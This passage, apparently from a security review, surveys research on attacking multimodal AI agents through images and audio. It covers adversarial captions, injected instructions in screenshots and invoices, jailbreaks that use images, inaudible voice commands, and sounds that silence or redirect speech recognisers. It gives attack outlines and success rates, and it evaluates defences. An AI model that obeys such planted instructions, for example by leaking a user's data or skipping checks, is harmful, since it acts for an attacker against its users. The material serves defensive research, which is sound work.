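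For a captioner with published parameters, the researchers calculated pixel changes that made it likely to write a sentence of their choosing. For models whose parameters are secret, they used several versions of CLIP, a published model that scores how well a picture matches a description. They altered the picture until the CLIP models matched it to the attacker's description, and relied on the target models making the same mistake.

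| What the planner received besides the page text | Attack | Success against GPT-4V, June 2024 | Success against GPT-4o, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and captions from the published captioner | On the captioner | 75% for false beliefs, 57% for changed goals | 31% |
| Screenshot and captions written by the planner's own model | Through CLIP | 43% | 19% |
| Screenshot only | Through CLIP | 21% | 10% |

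An attacker who knows the captioner's parameters can control its output almost completely. In the later tests, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's text. Wu and colleagues print twelve examples of their target text, some of which are instructions several sentences long and quite unlike a caption. The captioner reproduced eleven of them word for word. The test for a security boundary assumes that the attacker writes the transcriber's output, and in this case that is nearly true.

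When the researchers asked GPT-4V to describe the altered pictures, it did so accurately 95% of the time. Within the agent, the same model received an accurate screenshot and a false caption, and it acted on the caption. The later version found a similar imbalance when the attacker typed text directly into a listing. GPT-4o pursued the attacker's goal in 40% of those cases, even though it also had the screenshot.

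Giving these agents captions alongside the pixels helped with ordinary tasks, as Koh and colleagues had found, but it also made the agents easier to attack, because the captioner was easier to fool than the planner. Wu and colleagues describe this as giving an attacker who controls only an image the same power as one who can write text on the page. Without the captioner, the attacker had to use the weaker CLIP attack.

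The experiments did not test a text-only planner, because the captions always came with a screenshot. A planner without a screenshot can't check a caption against the image, so it might follow a false one more often than these agents did. The 92% figure is a rough upper limit for the attack on the captioner, because it is the rate for a planner that always follows the captions. GPT-4o's rate was much lower, at 31%, but GPT-4o could also see the image, and some of its resistance may come from training that ranks trusted instructions above untrusted ones.

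### Attacks on current captioners

The models in those tests are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked recent commercial models without access to their parameters. They altered the first picture in each of 100 pairs, within the same limit of 16 steps, so that published image encoders would represent it similarly to the second. They then asked the commercial models to describe the altered pictures. The description matched the second picture in 60% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two more published models to the calculations raised the rates to 73%, 75% and 99%.

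The ability to reason about images did not help much. OpenAI's o3, which can examine a picture as part of its reasoning, gave the attacker's description 98% of the time, sometimes after remarking on odd marks in the image. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows a different attack working through the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude models. In one example, all three described a picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings.

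Perturbations often do not survive transcription. The changes that controlled Wu and colleagues' captioner had almost no effect on GPT-4V, because the researchers had computed them for another model. Zhao and colleagues found that all the attacks they tried, including their own, remained weak against the two GPT-6 models when colour shifts were limited to 4 steps. An attacker who wants reliable results against a secret captioner needs larger changes or several published models to practise on.

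Such an attacker also has less control over the wording. Zhao and colleagues' method steers the scene that a model describes. All the keywords that people had listed for a target picture appeared in only 20% of GPT-6 Astra's descriptions, 16% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 48% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's. An attack of this kind could make a captioner report the wrong product in a photograph. Changing one account number into another, or inserting a complete instruction to the planner, would require more precision than these results show. Wu and colleagues achieved that precision because the captioner they attacked was published. A firm that chooses a small open captioner because it is cheap or runs on the firm's own machines is therefore exposed to the more dangerous form of the attack.

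Wu et al. and Zhao et al. attacked models that describe scenes. Neither group measured how easily an attacker could change the digits that a dedicated text reader reports.

Better transcription doesn't help against false content in an image, such as a forged account number. A perfect captioner would copy the false content accurately, making the planner more likely to rely on it.

### Hardening the captioner

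A simple change is self-captioning, in which the planner's own model writes the captions. The attacker can then no longer use the separate captioner's published parameters. In Wu and colleagues' tests against GPT-4o, self-captioning lowered the attack success rate from 31% with a weak separate captioner to 19%, but removing captions entirely lowered it further, to 10%.

The likely reason is that the altered image filled only a small part of a screenshot, often beside honest text about the product, while a captioner that describes pictures one by one sees the image alone and at full size. In a simplified test by Wu and colleagues, the attack succeeded 13% of the time with a small image in a large screenshot beside text describing the original picture. It succeeded 55% of the time when the image took up more of the screen and that text was missing. With self-captioning, the call that reads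 the picture must also run without tools, even though the same model has tools when it plans.

Another defence is to compare the captions with those from a second captioner. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe every image separately and override the first captioner where the two disagreed. This cut the success of the captioner attack almost to zero, but it multiplied the number of model calls, since 70% of the pages had more than ten images. The second captioner can also be attacked. The CLIP attack had put the attacker's content into 38% of GPT-4o's captions, so the researchers give 38% as the highest success rate a determined attacker could achieve against this defence.

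Agreement between two captioners is good evidence only if they fail on different pictures. Models from three companies all took the pizza for elephants, so a vote among them would have accepted the wrong caption. That was a chosen example, not a measured rate, but attackers who compute their changes on several published models at once are looking for errors that many models share. Agreement does not protect against a legible injection, because two accurate captioners will copy the same text. Some computer-use agents apply similar checks between the models that perceive the screen (see the discussion of false observations).

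Simpler defenses had little effect. Wu and colleagues told the agent to trust the images over the captions and to ignore instructions in the page, but this made no difference. When GPT-4o reworded the untrusted text before the planner read it, the attack's success rate fell from 31% to 27.5%.

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) uses a single captioner. Cropping, blurring or compressing an image often removes a perturbation's effect, so VALD makes ten altered copies of each picture and compares them with the original inside the captioner's image encoder, the part that turns pixels into numbers. The encodings of an ordinary picture and its copies differ little, and about 95% of unattacked pictures pass at this stage. For the rest, the captioner describes the original and all ten copies. If the descriptions diverge, a larger language model merges them into one caption, keeping only what most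 of them agree on.

The researchers tested three existing attacks on three small captioners and scored each caption from 0 to 1 by how close its meaning was to that of a caption written by a person. One captioner, LLaVA, scored 0.722 on unattacked pictures. The attack that damaged it most lowered its score to 0.268, and VALD raised it back to 0.716. M-Attack, the predecessor of Zhao and colleagues' method, lowered the score to 0.360, and VALD raised it to 0.673. With SmoothVLM, an earlier defence that picks one caption from the majority group, LLaVA scored 0.679 and 0.667 under the same two attacks. With FARE, which retrains the image encoder on altered pictures, it scored 0.570 and 0.517, and its score on unattacked pictures fell to 0.672.

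VALD adds little delay when nobody is attacking. A picture that passes the first check takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 with no defence, and one that needs every stage takes 22.9 seconds. SmoothVLM takes 52.7 seconds for every picture. VALD's first two stages flagged at least 91% of the attacked pictures in every test, and most of the attacks they missed changed the caption very little.

These are good results against attackers who don't know about the defence. It is less clear how well it would work against an attacker who does, and one of Kadvil and colleagues' comparisons gives reason for doubt. M-Attack crops the picture repeatedly while computing its changes, so the changes survive cropping. When the defence used only cropped copies, the score under M-Attack stayed at 0.359, no better than with no defence. Mixing several kinds of alteration restored the protection, but all three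 attacks predate VALD and none of them targets the whole mixture. An attacker could try to compute changes that survive every alteration in the mixture, just as M-Attack's changes survive cropping.

Most of the captions can also be wrong. In one case, the picture showed two motorcycles, but most captions of the altered copies described three, and so did the merged caption. Using more copies can lower the score. Against M-Attack, it fell from 0.673 with ten copies to 0.640 with twelve, perhaps because repeated errors begin to be mistaken for agreement.

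Measuring success by closeness in meaning is a problem for an invoice, because a caption can be very close to the right one and still have a wrong digit in the account number. Merging captions also doesn't protect against the printed line that tells the assistant to skip its checks. Because that line is in the picture, it can appear in the captions of most copies, and a rule that keeps whatever most captions agree on would tend to keep it. The model that merges the captions also reads the line and could obey it.

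## Whether models obey text more readily than images or sound

When a transcriber copies a hostile line from a photographed invoice into a caption, the planner receives the same words as text. This change matters if models treat instructions in text differently from instructions in images. Two published defences convert in opposite directions, and both worked in their designers' tests. ECSO (2024) converts images to text because the models of the time refused harmful requests more reliably in text. Pictionary (2026) converts text to images because models follow injected instructions less often when they arrive as images.

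### Converting images to text to restore refusals

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, found that adding a picture could stop a model from refusing. They paired each of 1,110 harmful requests with a harmless picture that the model did not need in order to answer. All five models they tested gave harmless responses nearly every time without the pictures, but four of them did so only about 20% of the time with the pictures. They suggest that models learn to refuse from text, and that image data shifts the input away from what that training covered. The models could still recognise harmful answers after writing them. Two of them correctly classified more than 95% of 1,000 responses as safe or unsafe.

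ECSO, named after the paper's title, uses both findings:

1. The model answers the user's request with the image in view.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If it judges the answer safe, the user receives it and the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the model describes the image in words, with the user's request in view so that the caption includes the relevant details.
4. The model answers again from the request and the caption, without the image. The prompt for this step also tells it to answer in a harmless and ethical way.

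The main test used MM-SafetyBench, a collection of malicious requests, most of which have the harmful part in the image. Gou and colleagues used eight of its thirteen categories because even text-only models did poorly on the others. When the image showed a harmful phrase as plain lettering, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, gave harmless responses 31.7% of the time without ECSO and 90.3% with it. When the phrase appeared under a generated picture, ECSO raised the share from 32.1% to 86.4%.

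The change of format accounts for only part of this gain. Asking the same questions entirely in text, without ECSO, produced 81.9% harmless responses, fewer than with it. Gou and colleagues attribute the difference to ECSO's wording about harmless and ethical answers. When they left the image in view during the last step, LLaVA gave 85.6% harmless responses to the requests with harmless pictures, compared with 91.8% when the image was removed. It had started at about 20%, so most of the improvement on those requests did not depend on removing the image. Removing it mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the image carries the harmful content.

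Others have found ECSO less effective. In *Tit-for-Tat*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that ECSO reduced attack success from 78.3% to 73.5% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, and from 91.9% to 79.9% on Qwen-VL-Chat. They attribute the limited effect to unstable conversion of images to text and the underlying language models' weakness against jailbreaks. They were presenting a competing defence and used a different automatic judge, so their results are not directly comparable with those of Gou and colleagues. Gou and colleagues acknowledge that ECSO is limited by the language model's ability to recognise and refuse harmful requests.

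Yin, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *TAIJI*, object that ECSO is unsuitable for uses such as autonomous driving because it needs an extra query and discards visual context. An example from Gou and colleagues' own tests shows how much can depend on the caption. The model was asked a question that depended on where two elephants stood. It answered correctly when the caption was written with the question in view and included their positions, but got it wrong when a general caption left them out.

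### An unrelated image makes ECSO work better

*Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) casts doubt on whether transcription is what makes ECSO work. The researchers disguised harmful requests as code-completion exercises or formal logic problems and sent them as text to five commercial models, with and without an unrelated image.

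On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the requests disguised as code succeeded 83% of the time both with no defence and with ECSO. With the unrelated image attached, ECSO cut the rate to 10%. This 73-percentage-point drop was the largest in the study, but the image lowered attack success under ECSO by at least 20 points in eight of the ten combinations of model and disguise. Without ECSO, attaching the image had little effect.

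The image was a typed description of a mountain landscape. A blank white square worked almost as well, lowering the rate on the same model from 84% without ECSO to 14% with it. Neither image contains anything harmful, so converting harmful image content to text can't explain the drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ECSO's captioning and second answer run only when an image is present. If they are right, the benefit comes from having the model answer again under a safety instruction. They could not inspect the commercial systems, but they also found the pattern in three open models running without any company's filter, though it was weak in one.

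Attaching an image to every request is impractical because it raised the share of harmless requests that the models refused from 3–22% to 20–79%. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried attaching an image only when a detector flagged a request as disguised. Refusals of harmless requests fell back to about normal, but the detector caught only 12–16% of the requests disguised as logic, so most of the protection against those was lost.

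In one test of a caption-based defence, the attacker chose the image so that its caption would tell the model not to refuse. This raised attack success on GPT-4o mini from 6% to 24%, still far below the 78% with no defence. Many of the successes were only unfinished code. The test covered 50 requests and one model, but it shows that a caption can carry the attacker's instructions.

### Harmful requests in images on newer models

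Putting a harmful request in an image does not reliably get it past newer models' refusals, which weakens ECSO's original premise. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four models the same 1,000 harmful prompts as text and as images of black text on a white background. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the prompts as text and at most 7.7% as images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 46.6% as text and 21.6% as images, and Mistral-Large-3 with 85.0% as text and 75.5% as images. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the format made almost no difference (48.9% as text and 48.2% as images).

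These figures come from the type size at which each model was most vulnerable, so unreadable lettering does not explain the gap. Some prompts contained character strings computed to defeat text models, which may lose their effect as images. GPT-4o's compliance with those prompts fell from 76.4% as text to 4.9% as images, but its compliance with ordinary jailbreak wording also fell, from 10.1% to 2.2%. In a companion post, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues caution that other fonts, layouts or backgrounds could change the results.

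Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that developers have largely blocked the simple trick of writing a harmful request in a picture. Their disguised requests succeeded no more often as images than as text when no defence was in place. ECSO's premise that images suppress refusals therefore describes the models of 2023 and 2024 better than more recent ones.

### Turning untrusted text into images

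*Render Before Reading*, the source of the fake-invoice attacks described earlier, proposes a defence called Pictionary. It converts all untrusted text, such as emails and tool outputs, into images before the model receives it. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay as text. The defence relies on the model being able to read text in an image but being less likely to obey it, and does not try to find or remove the attacker's instructions.

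The researchers first tested this with 21 pairs of harmless instructions that no response could satisfy together, such as requests to reply "HELLO" and to reply "GOODBYE". Six models received one instruction of each pair as text and the other in an image. The researchers swapped the formats and the order and ran every combination five times, for 420 queries per model. When a model received only one instruction, it almost always followed it in either format. When it received both, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text about twice as often as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. The other four models fell in between.

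This measures a preference between two instructions, neither of which came from an attacker. The researchers then tested injections on ten models with two sets of tasks. In DirectInject, the model answers questions about a document that also contains an instruction to call an unrelated tool. AgentDojo tests agents that use tools over several steps in settings such as banking, travel and office work. The fixed attacks used seven templates that did not change during the test.

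The adaptive attacks came from two programs and seven human experts. One program used reinforcement learning to write short endings for an injection, and the other rewrote whole injections based on the model's responses. The experts spent a total of 144 hours attacking four of the models by hand, at a cost of about $20,000. The programs optimised attacks separately for text and images, while the experts could use either format. The researchers pooled all the successful attacks and tried them on six models. They counted a combination of banking task and attacker's goal as broken if any attack in the pool worked.

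The table gives attack success rates, first with the untrusted content as text and then with the same content as an image.

| Model | Fixed attacks, DirectInject | Fixed attacks, AgentDojo | Pooled adaptive attacks, AgentDojo banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0% | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
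| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0% | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% → 0% | 14.6% → 0% | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% → 58.9% | 60.8% → 22.3% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% → 64.3% | 32.3% → 23.8% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 83.1% → 41.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100% → 97.8% |

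Images never made an attack more successful, but how much they protected each model varied greatly. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most against the adaptive attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 already resisted most attacks as text, so images helped them only slightly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite seemed partly protected against the fixed attacks, but the adaptive ones succeeded almost every time, partly because an attacker can optimise text for images. On DirectInject, endings optimised for text succeeded against this model 14.3% of the time when drawn as images, while endings optimised for images succeeded 56.1% of the time.

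Claude Haiku 4.5's 97.6% attack success rate with text depends on the researchers' instruction to act without asking for clarification. In trials with its default instructions, no attack succeeded, but the model often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. The comparison between formats is still fair, since both used the same instruction, but the rate overstates how easy the model is to attack in ordinary use.

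Reading errors explain little of the protection. When transcribing images of AgentDojo pages, all ten models got at least 97.2% of the words right. A misread account number could still make an attack fail by sending the money to the wrong place, so the researchers also counted as successes any attempts to carry out the attacker's goal with wrong or missing details. This raised the success rate of the fixed attacks by at most 6.2 percentage points for images and 5.4 for text.

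The look of the image also seems to matter. When the researchers placed the same text inside a mock page of search results, attack success on three models fell by a further 6 to 8 points. Resembling reference material may make a model more likely to treat the page's contents as information rather than instructions, but the test didn't establish the cause.

The Pictionary filter assumes that the attacker supplies text, which the defender draws in plain black type. An attacker who sends a picture, such as a photographed invoice, controls every pixel, including the lettering and layout. *Render Before Reading* states that the defence offers no protection against attacks that arrive as images.

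### Speech and exact characters

The researchers also converted the untrusted documents to synthetic speech and gave two models the recordings without a transcript. The fixed attacks on DirectInject succeeded against GPT-Audio Mini 27.3% of the time as text and 1.3% as speech. Against Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rates were 50.5% and 15.8%. The real difference for Qwen may be larger, because its provider blocked one of the seven attack templates in text before it reached the model. The lower rates for speech suggest that the gap is not specific to vision. The test covered only two models and no adaptive attacks, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

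GPT-Audio Mini answered all of the user's questions correctly when it received the attacked documents as text, but only 91.3% when it received them as speech. Images also lose information. On 100 software repair tasks, success fell from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5 when the models received images instead of text, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%. The agent has to quote existing code exactly to edit it, so one missing underscore makes the edit fail. With images, 37.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's edits failed because the quoted code did not match, compared with 0.8% with text, though the agent could often recover by trying again.

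Success fell less on tasks that don't need exact copying, by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points in customer-service conversations. The invoice falls between these cases, because a planner can understand what a bill is for and still get the account number wrong. When copying from images, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 92.7% of strings such as amounts, account numbers and addresses right. Many of its errors were in long runs of digits, where it miscounted a zero, for example.

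Drawing every tool output as an image also raised the cost of running the agents by 26% to 55% in these repair and customer-service tests.

### Why models treat the formats differently

*Render Before Reading* attributes the difference to models learning to follow instructions mainly from written examples. In training, models usually describe images or answer questions about them, and transcribe speech. A model can therefore learn to read a command in an image without learning to act on it as readily as it would if the command were text.

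The researchers tested this by comparing four open models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised attack success on Qwen3.5-9B from 2.4% to 69.0% for text but only from 0% to 4.8% for images. On InternVL3.5-1B, attack success rose from 14.3% to 90.5% for text and stayed at 0% for images. But the largest of the four, InternVL3.5-38B, already had a wide gap before tuning: attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time through text and 2.4% through images. Instruction tuning seems to widen the gap, but it is not the only source.

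In a more direct experiment, the researchers drew 12,379 harmless written instructions as images and trained three open models to follow them. Attacks in images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, although the training data contained no attacks. This is good evidence that the protection depends on training. It doesn't show exactly how far the gap between text and images closed, because the researchers did not measure attacks in text after the training or train comparison models on the same instructions in text form.

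The gap may therefore shrink as developers train models to operate computers from screenshots or to take spoken orders. A firm that relies on this gap for security would need to test each new version of its model, because an update that makes the model better at following instructions in images could also weaken the defence.

### Refusing a request and obeying a stranger

ECSO and Pictionary do not conflict, because they address different behaviours. ECSO helps a model refuse harmful requests from its own user, as in a jailbreak, while Pictionary helps it ignore instructions from a third party, as in prompt injection.

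*Render Before Reading* argues that refusal and instruction-following are both weaker for images than for text because training concentrates on text. Converting an image to text can therefore make a model more likely to refuse a forbidden request, but also more likely to act on a plausible instruction.

The same distinction may explain the results on harmful requests in newer models. A jailbreak in an image succeeds only if the model treats the words as a request and then doesn't refuse. If developers have improved refusals for images, and models are still less likely to follow instructions in images than in text, both effects should now make image jailbreaks less successful than text ones. That would fit Balakrishnan and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and Claude, though their experiment did not separate the two effects.

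Research on whether models "trust" text more than images mostly concerns whether they believe what the text says, which is different from whether they obey it. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired pictures with contradictory captions, such as a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat, and asked models about either the picture or the caption. Models often answered from the wrong source, but they differed in which source they favoured. *When Language Overrules* (2025) reports that models pay disproportionate attention to text over images and video, and that in one setting they neglected the non-text inputs most when those inputs were most important.

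*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers blurred pictures and added noise to text in controlled amounts. The models' answers shifted towards whichever source was clearer. Much of their apparent preference for text came from the text being stronger evidence, with a bias towards one format adding to the effect or offsetting it. This could help explain why agents believed false captions over accurate screenshots, since a caption states its claim outright. The paper doesn't show whether the same agents would obey a command in a caption.

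### What this implies for a transcriber

If models obey text more readily than images, transcribing an image into free text may make them more likely to follow an instruction in it. This is an inference that has not been tested on agents that take actions. Pictionary's experiments convert text to images, while a transcriber converts to text what an attacker designed as an image. The nearest direct evidence is Liu and colleagues' test of Qwen3-VL-8B, which followed planted commands far more often in extracted text than in page images. That test used one small model to answer questions about documents, and the commands only changed its answers.

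Transcribing images lowers attack success only if *s* × *t* is less than *i*, where *s* is the share of hostile instructions that survive transcription, and *t* and *i* are the shares that the planner obeys as text and as images. In the pooled results for GPT-5.4 mini, *t* is 83.3% and *i* is 31.0%, so the transcriber would have to lose or neutralise about 63% of the instructions to break even. The break-even figure is about 90% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the instructions that survive are as persuasive as the ones that don't. But an accurate transcriber keeps most of the text, so for the first two models the transcript could easily be more dangerous than the image.

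In some tests, however, adding text to images made attacks less successful. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) reports tests of computer-using agents that received either a screenshot alone or a screenshot with a text outline of the page. The outline lowered the attack success rate for six of the seven agents, for example from 66.2% to 54.2% for one based on GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that text helps a model notice an injection. The outline also made some agents worse at ordinary tasks, so part of the drop may be due to lower ability. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, adding extracted text and warnings to document images also reduced successful attacks.

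In both studies, the model still had the image, so neither tested what happens when text replaces it. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a text-only condition. On an imitation calendar site, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 8.7% of the time when the agent had only the page outline and 10.5% when it also had a screenshot. With about 105 attempts in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment lacked an image-only condition, and the outline came from the page's code rather than from a transcriber.

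A direct test would give the same planner the same attacked images in one of three forms: the image itself, a word-for-word transcript, or a neutral description that mentions an instruction without repeating it. The user's request, the tools and the label on the untrusted content would stay the same. Attackers would tailor their attacks to each form, since an attack written for text may work poorly in an image.

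The experimenters would record whether each instruction survived transcription and whether the planner then tried to follow it. Otherwise, a low success rate could mean that the transcriber missed the instruction or that the planner resisted it. They would also need to test several planners, because the difference between text and images was large for Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost absent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite under adaptive attack. If the planners obeyed surviving instructions more often in transcripts than in images, the inference would be correct for those models, and a developer could compare the increase with the number of instructions the transcriber removes.

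## Transcripts of speech and other audio

The firm's assistant may also receive voice messages or take spoken requests through an office microphone. Its developer can give the sound to an *audio model*, a language model that accepts recordings directly and chooses the actions itself, or use a chain in which a speech recogniser transcribes the sound for a text-only planner. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes the chain as still widely used because it is modular and works with existing text models, although transcription discards acoustic information.

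The two designs can behave similarly on ordinary speech. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared audio models with chains built on the same language models. Ultravox was almost indistinguishable from its matching chain, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. The chains did better than the audio models in background noise.

The designs can differ more under attack. An audio model converts a recording into an internal representation that holds much more than words, so an attacker can search for sounds that push the model towards an action without resembling any instruction. In a chain, where a recogniser transcribes the recording for a planner, a sound can influence the planner only by changing the transcript. The chain should therefore remove sounds that steer an audio model but match no words. It still passes on spoken instructions and any text that an attacker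 makes the recogniser write by altering the audio.

### Sounds that hijack audio models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, attacked thirteen audio models. They assumed that the attacker knows the model's parameters and can alter a recording, such as a meeting or a song, before someone gives it to the model. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. They computed changes to a 15-second recording that made the model give a chosen response across 100 different user requests. They also favored changes that drew the model's attention away from the request and towards the recording. To hide the changes, they shaped them like the echo of a room.

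On 100 new requests, the attacks had average success rates of 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing the user's request to misusing tools. Among the three models that could use tools, an altered recording made Ultravox email the user's calendar entries to the attacker in 95% of trials, Phi-4-Multimodal in 83%, and Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm first, in 59%. Ultravox's similarity to a chain on ordinary speech therefore doesn't show that it can resist audio designed to attack it.

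Chen and colleagues also sent recordings that had worked on their own copies of the models to commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI. The recordings caused tool misuse in 58% of attempts on Microsoft's agent, 65% on Mistral's smaller agent and 41% on a larger Mistral agent, which has the same audio encoder as the researchers' copy but a different language model. Each agent had a closely related model with published parameters, so these rates don't apply to unrelated closed models.

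Warning the model about injections and giving it examples lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. When the model checked its own responses, it caught 28% of the attacks. A detector that compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the request caught 93%, but only 69% when the attacker adapted the recording to draw less attention.

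The study did not test a separate transcription stage, so the case for the chain rests on how the attack works. The researchers computed the changes to control one audio model's response, so a recogniser with different parameters would probably transcribe the original speech, perhaps with some errors. This is less certain if the recogniser shares components with the attacked model. Qwen2-Audio, for example, uses the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025, *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*). The result for the larger Mistral agent shows that some attacks transfer between models that share an encoder.

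Chen and colleagues supplied all their recordings as files and did not play them through a loudspeaker. They used automatic sound-quality scores, not human listeners, to measure how noticeable the changes were.

### Instructions played while the user speaks

*Piggybacking on Perception*, published in July 2026, tests a nearby attacker who plays an instruction while the user is talking to the agent. This attacker needs no access to the model. The researchers made 2,160 attack recordings with ten methods and tried them on eleven agents that take audio input directly. Some methods shift the instruction to frequencies that people can't hear, and others distort it until it resembles noise. The rest leave it audible but hard for the user to follow, for example by using a foreign language.

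Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average attack success rate, 69.10%, and the mean over all eleven agents was 49.37%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 26.95%, but it completed only 42% of users' instructions without an attack, so its low rate may simply reflect difficulty following speech. The attacks also reduced the average share of users' instructions that the agents completed from 76% to 25%.

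Success depended more on the attack method than on the agent. Instructions carried on ultrasound succeeded 82% of the time and those in a foreign language 72%, while whispered ones succeeded 6% of the time. In physical tests at a distance of half a metre, average success fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it stood at a right angle. On the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent, inaudible instructions succeeded about 60% of the time, and the 20 volunteers seldom noticed them. In one demonstration, the phone sent the user's live location to the attacker.

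These recordings contain words, so a chain would probably pass many of them on. A multilingual recogniser can transcribe an instruction in a foreign language. The ultrasonic method dates from 2017, when it was used against voice assistants built on speech recognisers. It exploits a flaw in microphones, which turn the ultrasound back into ordinary speech before any software processes it. A recogniser might fail to transcribe the noise-like recordings. *Piggybacking on Perception* doesn't show how many instructions would survive transcription, because none of its agents received a transcript instead of the sound.

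The study uses a recogniser only inside its proposed defence, which works in three steps:

1. Software splits the recording into a main track and a secondary one, and ignores the secondary track if it is very quiet.
2. It compares the voices on the two tracks.
3. If they differ, a recogniser transcribes the secondary track, and the software blocks the input if the transcript contains meaningful speech.

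Across the ten methods, the defence lowered average attack success from 49% to about 14%, though ultrasonic instructions still succeeded 34% of the time. It blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests when the background noise came from a station, a street, a bus or a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. The firm's office may resemble that meeting room. The defence is also less reliable against a recording or a good clone of the user's own voice, which the researchers left for later tests.

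### Making a recogniser write the attacker's words

An attacker who faces a chain can target the recogniser instead. Whisper is a convenient target because its parameters are public. In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), Olivier and Raj altered 17 clips to make Whisper transcribe them as a command to open a malicious website. They succeeded on 53% to 100% of the clips, depending on the version of Whisper, and on 82% with the largest version.

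The attack needed a separate calculation for each clip, which took about 25 minutes for a medium-sized version, and it worked only on digital files. Neither limit would protect an assistant that reads voice messages, because the sender has plenty of time and supplies the file.

Later attacks reused one sound across recordings. Whisper ends each transcript by producing an end marker. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper produce this marker first, leaving the transcript empty. Placed before the speech, the sound silenced more than 97% of clips on each of eight versions of Whisper, although each version needed its own sound. A planner that receives an empty transcript of a customer's cancellation may go ahead with the order. In the mixed wiring, where a developer scans the transcript for injections but gives the recording to an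 audio model, an empty transcript passes the scan whatever the recording contains.

Whisper can also translate speech into English, and the developer uses a setting to choose between transcription and translation. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) found a sound that overrides this setting. A quiet 0.64-second version placed before French speech made Whisper translate about 43% of recordings it should have transcribed, and a much louder 5.12-second version did so for about 98%. Whisper usually translated a recording completely or not at all.

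This attack can select only a task the model already knows. Whisper has two, but a general audio model used as a transcriber has many more. Ma and colleagues tested two such models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech. A 3.2-second sound silenced 100% of Qwen2-Audio's outputs and 98.5% of Granite-Speech's when the models always picked the most likely next token. When Granite-Speech compared several possible continuations, the rate fell to 46%. The researchers also built sounds intended to silence a model only for speakers of a particular gender or language, which a developer would find harder to notice in testing.

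Sounds computed for one recogniser often fail on another. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, made a sound that silenced 95% of clips on one small version of Whisper and none on a smaller one. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports better transfer from instead altering an internal representation of the speech and regenerating the audio from it. This attack works across Whisper versions and on recognisers of another design, but the study did not test it on commercial services.

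Other work has attacked closed systems. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists a 2020 over-the-air attack on commercial voice devices and a 2021 attack on cloud recognition services. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that its attack transferred to Microsoft's Azure recogniser. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes a method for protecting speakers' privacy that spoiled the transcripts of four commercial services. Three rival methods, designed to produce a fixed phrase in the transcript, did well against some of the services and poorly against others. Spoiling a transcript is much easier than choosing its words, so these results are only weak evidence that an attacker could make an unfamiliar commercial recogniser transcribe a chosen instruction.

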